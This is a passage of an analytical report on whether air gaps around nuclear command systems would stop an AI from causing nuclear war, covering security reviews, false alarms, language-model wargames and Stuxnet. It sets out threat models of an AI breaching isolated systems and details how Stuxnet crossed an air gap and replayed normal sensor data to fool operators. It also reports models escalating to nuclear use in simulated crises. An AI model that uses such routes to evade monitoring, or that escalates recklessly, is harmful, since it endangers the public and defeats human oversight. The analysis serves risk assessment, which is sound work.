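Some of the safety credited to the air gap around American nuclear weapons may come from other protections, such as the age of the computers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a system for coordinating the nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer and eight-inch floppy disks. (The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019.) Few attackers know how such a machine works, and ordinary malicious software won't run on it. An old computer isn't necessarily isolated, though, since even a machine from 1975 can be connected to a telephone line.

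Old equipment also has weaknesses. Unal and Lewis point out that its designers gave little thought to hostile software, so an intruder who got in might find few defences. Hays agrees that old and analogue equipment avoids some modern attacks, but he sees a growing risk where the military connects it to newer digital parts.

Codes and two-person rules are useful even after an attacker has entered the network. If an AI took over a relay station, it could send a missile crew any message, but the crew's two officers would reject one without the right codes, even if they did not know that anyone had broken in.

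| Protection | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Attacks that arrive over a network | Software or false data that someone carries in, or that arrives inside a new part |
| Old hardware | Attack tools written for common modern systems | An attacker who has studied the old system, or who enters through newer equipment attached to it |
| Launch codes | Forged orders | A genuine order that the president gives on false information |
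| Two-person rule | One disloyal or mistaken officer | Two officers who both believe the same false message |
| Two kinds of sensor | A fault or deception that affects one kind | False data that enters after the two streams meet |

The scenario in the last row has already happened by accident. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which assesses attack warnings, produced a false report of missiles heading for the United States. The fault was in the equipment that handled the sensors' data, not in the sensors themselves.

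Mainly because of these other protections, a weak air gap would not mean an AI could launch missiles. In *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) worked with former officials and military leaders to examine four ways a cyberattack could lead to disaster. They thought attackers could "absolutely" cause a false warning. They considered an unauthorized launch through a forged order less credible than the other scenarios, but thought the risk might grow.

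Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, makes the best case that a takeover would be very difficult. Nearly every serious cyberattack needs software engineered for the particular target and a great deal of intelligence about it. NC3 is complex, secret and closely watched, and its operators can use different kinds of equipment on parallel routes so that one flaw does not disable everything. Lindsay thinks defenders may have the advantage when the target is this complex and valuable.

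His argument was about human hackers, and AI weakens part of it. The British tests in the previous section show that AI can now do days of expert attack work in sequence, so custom engineering takes less human labor. But an AI would still have to learn how a secret system works, and it could not easily rehearse the attack on a copy. It would also need to avoid detection, since operators who suspected an intrusion could switch to other routes.

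### What the reviewers found

Official doubts about the security of these systems go back at least to 2013, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. According to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, the report found that the United States could not count on its most important computer systems to keep working if a skilled and well-funded opponent attacked them. It also concluded that no technical measures could protect the Pentagon comprehensively.

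That finding covers military computing in general. On nuclear forces, the board called for immediate action to find out whether the deterrent could survive the worst cyberattacks, which suggests that in 2013 nobody had shown that it could. In a second study, published in 2017, the board recommended that the Pentagon harden a "thin line" of essential strike systems. Federal News Network reports that the board also advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default".

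Three more reviews appeared in 2018. Unal and Lewis listed 13 areas of weakness, among them communications between command centres, targeting data and weather reports. Many of these are data flows that a weapon needs to be useful, so the military could not cut them off. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concluded that governments should assume hostile software may already be inside any system with digital components, including nuclear systems. They also noted that nuclear forces depend on things outside the military's control, such as the electricity grid.

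The third was the GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, which drew on tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of them. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another team, of two people, got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some officials in charge thought their systems were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic. The GAO did not name the weapons, so the public cannot tell whether any were nuclear. The findings are better evidence about the security habits of the people who build American weapons than about NC3, since most of NC3 was already decades old.

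The government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, was more reassuring. It acknowledged that cyberattacks had created new vulnerabilities but said that NC3 "remains assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answered that such a statement can be true only at the time it is made. Officials have a reason to sound confident, because deterrence depends on other countries believing that American weapons will work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative exists to reduce nuclear danger, so it has a reason to stress that danger. As of 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system.

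All these reviews are now at least eight years old, and Congress has since imposed new duties on the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service lists duties that include a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, an independent "Failsafe Review" of the risk that cyberattacks could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use, and a plan for cyber defence based on actual threats. It gives no results, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has fixed the problems the board described or found worse ones.

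The newest expert assessments are cautious. Cortino and Murphy think that the requirement for NC3 to work under attack is under increasing strain as the Pentagon adopts new kinds of network, but that survivability and cybersecurity remain a leading priority at Strategic Command. Hays thinks that present NC3 is wholly unprepared for an opponent with superintelligence. He does not explain how such an opponent would get in, so this is a warning rather than a finding, but he reasonably points out that the equipment the Pentagon is installing now may still be in service when superintelligence arrives.

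### From dedicated lines to shared networks

The United States is replacing much of NC3. Upkeep and modernization together will cost an estimated $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The programme includes new warning satellites, communications satellites and airborne command posts. The change in how the parts connect matters most for premise 2.

About a decade ago, Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, described a move from "point-to-point hardwire systems" to a network based on Internet Protocol, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A point-to-point system has a dedicated line between two places, and an attacker has to reach that line to interfere with it. A network based on Internet Protocol breaks data into small addressed packets, which routers pass along by whatever path is working. In May 2026, Cortino and Murphy wrote that the Pentagon was still upgrading NC3's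 communications to rely on "internet-like networks" and digital services, and that these may not have been proven against every kind of attack.

A network that uses Internet Protocol does not have to be connected to the internet, and a military could still put an air gap at its outer edge. There are also good reasons to want such a network. Linking every pair among *n* sites with dedicated lines takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 190 for 20 sites. On a shared network, each site needs only a few connections, and packets can go around a relay destroyed by an explosion, which is a large benefit for a system that has to work during a nuclear war.

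On a shared network, an intruder at one site can try to reach all the others, whereas a break-in on a dedicated line gives access to that line and whatever is at the other end. Protecting a shared network therefore depends much more on its outer defenses, which have to work at every site, and on software that limits movement inside. Attackers also know Internet Protocol well, but few have experience with a military circuit from the 1970s.

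Hays gives a similar account of the overall change from analogue to digital equipment. The change offers more speed and resilience and lets the parts of NC3 work together more easily, but it also exposes the system to malicious software, false signals and attempts to flood it with traffic, especially where new equipment meets old. Security would then depend more on the companies that supply chips and software.

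Satellites involve the same trade-off. The United States has relied on a few large warning satellites, which General John Hyten, another former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". A network of many smaller satellites would be harder to destroy. But the military strictly certifies that its existing warning satellites will do exactly what they should, and Hays reports that it is launching the newer networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. Some may contribute to NC3 without certification. He asks how much weight officers should give a warning from an uncertified satellite, when a warning from one of the older satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president.

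The connections between old and new equipment that worry Hays could last for decades. The Air Force plans to replace its Minuteman III missiles with Sentinel, a new missile, starting in the early 2030s. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reports that the Air Force may add a digital form of long-range radio to Sentinel's command system between 2031 and 2033. But Sentinel is late and over budget, and The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* cites a GAO warning that Minuteman III may have to stay in service through 2050.

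### AI that its owners carry across the gap

The people who run an isolated network can install an AI on it themselves without breaking the air gap. Premise 2 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the AI is outside and would have to break in.

AI models are already used on classified networks, including at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, for scientists there and at the two other weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. In June 2025 Anthropic said national security agencies were already using special versions of its Claude models in classified settings, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

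Scientists at Los Alamos design nuclear warheads and assess whether ageing ones would still explode as intended. They do not send orders to missile crews, and no public information suggests that the laboratory's Venado supercomputer is connected to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Pentagon's classified networks also carry a great deal of work unrelated to nuclear weapons, so putting an AI on one of them does not in itself give it access to the arsenal.

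These cases show that an isolated system can still contain AI. A model on a truly isolated network cannot take instructions from an outside server or coordinate with copies of itself elsewhere unless someone carries messages for it. But it still has any fault or hidden tendency it acquired in training, and misbehaviour is harder for its developer to monitor on a classified network than on the developer's own servers.

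Strategic Command intends to bring AI closer to its nuclear work. Hays quotes March 2025 testimony in which General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, saw opportunities for adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture" and said AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* (2026) reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, included AI among the technologies the command is bringing in. Hays says the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the points in NC3 where people make the critical decisions.

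The risk of using AI in nuclear command systems depends on its job. Hays rates AI that predicts when an antenna will need repair as low risk, and AI that sorts information for commanders as medium risk, because it changes what they see. He puts automated threat assessment by models that nobody can properly check in the highest category. Even a maintenance program would add new software to the system, with regular updates that somebody has to bring in.

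### The other eight arsenals

Premise 2 has to hold for all nine nuclear-armed countries, since an AI trying to start a nuclear war could choose the least protected one. For countries other than the United States, Unal and Lewis found only a handful of scattered public reports, most of them about ten years old.

Russia inherited a Soviet command system called Perimeter. A retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces wrote in 1994 that it was never fully automatic and that a crew had to carry out the launch, although many people believe it could respond to a nuclear strike automatically. Its current level of automation is unknown. Russia reportedly used only domestic computer hardware until shortly before Unal and Lewis wrote, and then began to import some. The imports may have given it better equipment, but they also gave foreign suppliers and intelligence services a possible way into its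 systems.

In 2017, critics complained that Britain's nuclear missile submarines used a version of Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. The defence ministry responded to wider criticism of old software on its ships by saying that the systems were up to date. An old operating system on a submerged submarine is less of a risk than it sounds, for the same reasons as in the American case, but it would matter if an infected device came aboard in port. Britain also has one channel of command that software cannot affect, the letters in which each prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if they lose all communications.

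The evidence on North Korea, however, suggests that attackers can reach missile systems. Newspapers have reported that the United States got into parts of the country's missile systems and caused test launches to fail. Investigators found British, American and South Korean parts in the wreckage of a North Korean rocket from 2012, and Unal and Lewis conclude that the missile programme is open to sabotage through its suppliers. Making a missile fail is very different from making one launch, but an attacker who can make one fail has still reached equipment that its owners wanted to protect.

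American planners have treated their rivals' nuclear command systems as reachable. Lindsay describes a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, which combined electronic warfare with other methods to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. It badly frightened the Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through spies. Lindsay thinks most nuclear states now have at least some ability to get into another state's NC3, although doing so is difficult. These studies give almost no specific information about whether the systems of China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan are isolated, so confidence in premise 2 for those countries rests mainly on the assumption that their governments are careful.

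## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without entering launch systems

Premise 3 of the argument from isolation is that AI could cause nuclear use only by getting into the systems that control the weapons. Even if those systems had a perfect air gap in all nine nuclear-armed countries, despite the doubts in the previous section, people would still decide whether to fire. They would rely on warnings, advice, news and guesses about the enemy, and AI can affect all of these, sometimes without anyone intending harm.

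### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his crew were monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer had classified a signal from one satellite as a missile launch in the United States. Within minutes it counted five launches and changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the screen showed the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

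The crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could see no launch in the satellite's picture. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives his reasons: a surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, the satellite system had been in full service for less than a year, and false alarms were known to happen. Petrov was never certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

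The likely cause was sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line when the siren sounded. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

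Podvig's evidence contradicts the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up to the General Staff, and Soviet leaders did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most, they would have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible for a launch order to reach the forces, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House thinks Petrov's report may have prevented even that command. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and one of them would certainly have recognized it as false.

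Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. His sources are mostly memoirs and interviews, because almost no documents are available, but he describes the procedure in detail and gives good reasons for it. The main protection was the Soviet policy of waiting. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to make attackers less certain, and that the old procedure has probably survived. If it hasn't, a similar error would be more dangerous now.

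An air gap would not have prevented the false alarm in 1983. The misleading data entered as light through the satellite's own sensor, not through a break-in or planted code, and the alarm then went up the chain of command over authorized lines.

### An AI in Petrov's place

Soviet designers were particularly proud that a computer, rather than a person, assessed the satellite data. A government that gave this job to modern AI would take this idea further. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers how an AI would have handled the American false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working warning computer. Because a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, Lin concludes that an AI judging only from the combined data would almost certainly have reported an attack.

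The Soviet Union had a similar scare in January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, and did not tell his superiors. Command centres as high as the General Staff received a warning of missiles from China. The early-warning army called off the warning about seven minutes before the projected impact.

Lin's conclusion applies to an AI that receives only sensor data. A current model could also read diplomatic reports, exercise schedules and computer logs, and might detect that someone had just loaded a tape. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so nobody could measure how well the model distinguishes an attack from a false alarm.

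A false warning can do harm even if nobody launches. American bomber and missile forces took several alert measures in response to false warnings in 1979 and 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, and Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the danger. During a crisis, an adversary who saw such measures might put its own forces on alert, and this would seem to confirm the original warning.

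On the other hand, better warning could make war less likely. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. AI is well suited to recognizing such patterns. Lin adds that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, giving leaders more time to think.

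People may trust a more reliable system too much. Podvig says the poor reliability of Soviet equipment was one of the things that reduced the danger, because operators expected errors. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one crew obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake.

An invented example shows how accuracy and trust interact. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

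(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

If AI makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, the chance that an alarm is real rises to only about 9%. AI in early warning could therefore lower the risk, but only if officers stay almost as sceptical as before. If their chance of believing a false alarm rises more than a hundredfold, say from 0.5% to 60%, they will act on false alarms more often than they did with the less accurate system.

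### Advice in a crisis

Leaders also need to know what an enemy intends and how they could respond. An AI could summarize thousands of intelligence reports, conclude that the enemy is about to strike, and rank the possible responses. With only minutes to decide, the staff could not read the original reports, so the president would rely on the AI's assessment and choose from its list. Psychologists call undue deference to a computer's conclusions "automation bias."

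Researchers have begun to test how language models reason about such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

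Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

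In 95% of games, the players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the enemy's homeland.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
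| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both times through the accident rule) |

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. A developer who tested the model only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it restrained, but a real missile warning leaves only minutes to respond.

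The game's rules probably explain part of the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models may have been playing to win a game with no real casualties. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Newer models have since replaced all three.

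A larger test produced much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five courses of action in 76 crisis scenarios. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, and none recommended actual use more than 1.9% of the time. The result does not contradict Payne's, because these were single decisions rather than long contests, but it does mean that 95% is a poor estimate of how often an AI adviser would favour nuclear weapons.

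The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. An official who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce different advice.

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. His experiment should therefore not be read as a forecast of machines starting wars, though the risk of bad advice remains. The study did not measure the effect of advice, because no human leader took part. A real president might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear strike, or might find that it confirmed what the generals were already saying.

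### Deceiving the people who decide

Launch codes cannot stop a genuine order that a president gives on false information, and AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce. According to Singer, faked video and images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. He does not link any of these cases to a nuclear alert.

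A fake video could contribute to a war without persuading anyone to launch. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours have clashed at their border, and a fabricated video shows a general on one side ordering missile units to leave their bases. A minister on the other side sees it on a private phone. The minister's government moves its own missiles as a precaution, and the neighbour's satellites detect the movement. Both sides are now responding to real events, so proving the video was fake may not calm them.

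False news has spread during a nuclear alarm before. In January 1995 a research rocket from Norway set off an alarm at a Russian early-warning radar, probably because the radar's operators had not received Norway's notice of the launch. The news agency Interfax, citing a source in the defence ministry, reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. The story did no harm, but Interfax took about an hour to withdraw it, which is longer than leaders would have before missiles arrived in a real attack.

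Governments have good defences against this kind of deception. They can compare a video with satellite images and intercepted messages, or telephone the other side. A forger would find it very hard to make all of this evidence agree. Leaders would also presumably demand much stronger proof before ordering a launch than before raising an alert. Deception is therefore more likely to start or worsen a crisis than to cause a launch directly. An air gap offers little protection against it, because the minister's phone is outside the gap.

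### Fear of losing hidden weapons

A country that expects some of its nuclear weapons to survive an attack can wait before it responds, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. Lin warns that an adversary that could locate submarines by combining AI with advanced sensors might be more tempted to try to destroy them all in a first strike. He describes this as a possibility, not a current capability.

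The danger comes from what each side expects the other to do. If one country becomes better at finding submarines, the other may worry about losing its ability to retaliate. It might then keep its weapons on higher alert or plan to fire them early in a crisis. Seeing this, the first country would have a stronger reason to strike before its opponent did. The Soviet Union avoided some of this pressure by planning to retaliate with the few weapons that survived an attack. In one document that Podvig cites, the Soviets assumed that only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

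To be confident of avoiding retaliation, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying each submarine. If it has an independent chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* submarines, its chance of destroying all of them is *p*ⁿ. For ten submarines, that is 0.1% when *p* is 50% and 35% when *p* is 90%. Even at 90%, the attacker would face retaliation about two times in three. But the chances may not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine might find all ten. A country with only one submarine at sea also has much less protection.

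Fear can have the same effect even if the technology does not work. Singer recalls that in the 1950s Americans wrongly believed the Soviets led in bombers and then in missiles. These beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. An enemy's AI is even harder to assess than its missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a computer is doing. For the same reason, Lin thinks nobody could verify an agreement to limit such AI.

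AI in a conventional war could also alarm a nuclear power. Lin imagines a country authorizing an AI to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is about to begin.

Better isolation would not help in either case. An AI that hunts for submarines runs on the attacker's own computers and uses data about the ocean, so it needs no access to the submarine's computers.

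### What human control covers

Singer makes a strong case that people will keep the decision to launch. According to the Chinese government's summary, US President Joe Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping stressed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control, instead of AI", over nuclear use. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that carrying out a president's nuclear decision should require human action. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, that have promised human control in some form.

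Laws can change, and Singer relies more on politics. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed to let it decide on nuclear war would probably lose power. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, Xi holds the authority to launch as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

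These commitments leave room for AI at earlier stages. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in strategic communications and in early warning, where the 1983 false alarm began. American policy since 2022 has also promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, which is broader than a promise about launching. But Lin says it is unclear whether such promises cover the assessment of warning data. He points out that a fully automated chain, from the satellites to a confident recommendation to the president, would technically keep a human in the loop.

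The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, makes a similar argument. It asks what human control means if leaders depend on assessments that AI produced, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they need AI to keep up. It says AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, but its examples of field use come from conventional conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any country used AI for any specific task in nuclear command. The concern is reasonable, but nobody outside government can say how large the danger is.

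Singer shares part of this concern. He doubts that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but he thinks AI adds to the risk through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. Both sides of this debate therefore reject premise 3, but they differ on what to do. Singer considers pledges to keep AI away from nuclear weapons purely symbolic and would rather restrict hypersonic missiles, which can cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular independent reviews that look for AI throughout its nuclear forces and their supporting systems. Such reviews could find an unreliable warning program before a crisis, but only if governments showed the reviewers where they use AI.

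## How well physical isolation has held

An air gap doesn't protect against a false warning or a forged video, but it might still keep intruders out of the weapons systems themselves. Premise 4 of the argument from isolation is that an air gap would keep out even a very capable adversary. Governments and laboratories have relied on physical isolation for decades. Several of its failures are public, and the harm from each depended largely on what got through.

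### Uranium, viruses and software

A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Few countries can make either. The material is heavy, and detectors can pick up its radiation, though shielding makes this harder. Guards can also weigh a store to check whether any is missing. Stolen material doesn't multiply, so a thief who takes one kilogram still has too little for a bomb.

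An outbreak can start from an invisible trace of a pathogen. If every infected person infects two more, a single case leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round. Weighing the samples would not reveal a theft, because a laboratory can regrow whatever a thief took. But most dangerous pathogens need living hosts to spread, and doctors can often stop transmission by isolating or vaccinating people.

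Anyone with access to software can copy it perfectly and leave the original in place. In 2016 a group calling itself the ShadowBrokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which could not get the copies back.

| | Smallest loss that matters | How the owner might notice | Chance of undoing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Kilograms | Weighing the stock; radiation detectors | Fair, because the material cannot multiply |
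| Pathogen | A trace | Often only when somebody falls ill | Depends on how it spreads and whether a vaccine exists |
| Software | One copy | Access records, if anyone checks them | Almost none once unknown people have copies |

These differences determine how good a barrier has to be. Ten sites that each have a 1% chance of a breach in any year would have three breaches on average over 30 years, and the chance of having none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a thief took a kilogram of enriched uranium each time, the total would be three kilograms, too little for a bomb, and the guards would have had three warnings. If all ten sites held the same dangerous program, the first breach would be about as bad as all three. A security record that is good enough for uranium could therefore be inadequate for software.

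Software is also easier to bring in than explosives. A saboteur can carry malware on a USB drive in a shirt pocket, which is too small to hide enough explosive to wreck a factory. One infected computer may be enough to infect the rest.

### Escapes from laboratories

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer in Birmingham, England, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, the year after the last natural case. She worked at the university's medical school, one floor above a laboratory where researchers studied the smallpox virus, according to Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021). She died on 11 September. Her mother, who caught the disease and survived, is the last person known to have contracted smallpox, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*.

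The usual explanation is that the smallpox virus travelled through a poorly maintained service duct, which would mean that the building itself failed to contain it. But Mark Pallen's book on the case offers a different explanation, according to a review by Mortimer (2018), so the route was still disputed 40 years later. Mortimer calls the laboratory's premises inadequate and doubts its purpose, which was to be able to identify any new poxvirus that might emerge once smallpox was gone.

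The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in 2004, after the previous year's epidemic had ended. *Preparation for the next pandemic* recounts that laboratory workers caught it and passed it on in the community and in hospitals. In the largest of these outbreaks, in China, nine people fell ill and one died before health officials ended the outbreak by tracing and quarantining contacts. The barrier between the virus and the people handling it failed, and the infected workers carried it out of the laboratory when they left.

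The documented escape that infected the most people was less deadly. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas and infected at least 10,000 people living nearby. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* attributes the accident to a ventilation failure and inadequate disinfection. The same two faults had caused an outbreak described in 1987 at a factory in Spain, where 28 of 164 workers had acute infections. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so the Lanzhou outbreak did not become an epidemic.

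Physical containment failed in all three cases. A vaccine and a small number of contacts limited the damage in Birmingham, quarantine limited it in China, and the biology of the bacterium limited it in Lanzhou. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and spread around the world may show what happens without such limits. Scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because it closely resembled a strain that had circulated from 1946 to 1957.

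### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-documented attack on an isolated industrial plant was against the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. The plant uses centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate its heavier and lighter forms. The computers that controlled them had no connection to the internet, but the attackers still got malicious software, now called Stuxnet, into the plant. According to a 2012 New York Times account summarized by ProPublica, the attack was a joint American and Israeli operation code-named Olympic Games.

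The attackers could exploit a physical weakness at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete European design that broke often. Iran worked around this by building centrifuges faster than they failed and by installing a protection system, which shut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate while the others in its group of 164 kept running. If too many shut off at once, the gas pressure rose, so the system also had valves to release the excess.

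Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, found two attacks in the code. The earlier one took over the centrifuges' protection system and closed valves so that gas flowed in but could not leave. The rising pressure strained the spinning rotors. Stuxnet first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then played them back in a loop, so the operators' screens would have shown a plant running normally.

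The second attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Stuxnet commanded them to speed up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through them. This attack was cruder than the first, and Langner thinks staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

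Journalists have given different accounts of how Stuxnet first crossed the air gap at Natanz. According to the New York Times, an Iranian unknowingly carried it in on a thumb drive. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that American and Israeli intelligence asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004, and that an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds that he went in several times, collected information that the attackers used to adapt the code, and returned with it on a USB drive around September 2007.

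The two accounts may be compatible. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant suggested in 2024 that the agent may not have known what he was planting, according to Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*. All these accounts rest largely on unnamed intelligence sources, so who carried the code in is less certain than what it did.

The later versions left better evidence, because each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had infected. The security company Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten, at five organizations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. In one case, the first infection came only 12 hours after the attackers finished the program. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that the program spread through office networks, then used removable drives to reach computers kept off those networks. Langner thinks that the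 attackers had lost their direct way in and relied on contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's, to bring infected laptops and drives to work.

Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of those installed, which Iran replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred the replacement from IAEA inspection reports. Officials close to the agency told them that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate, about 220 of the 8,692 then installed would fail in three months, so the losses were well above normal if they happened within that length of time.

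The timing fits Stuxnet, but Albright and colleagues could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges as the cause. Iran's president said only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", and another official said that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any harm. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though it stayed far below the centrifuges' design capacity. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out and baffle the engineers, because Iran had thousands of spares and a sudden mass failure would have delayed the programme by about as long.

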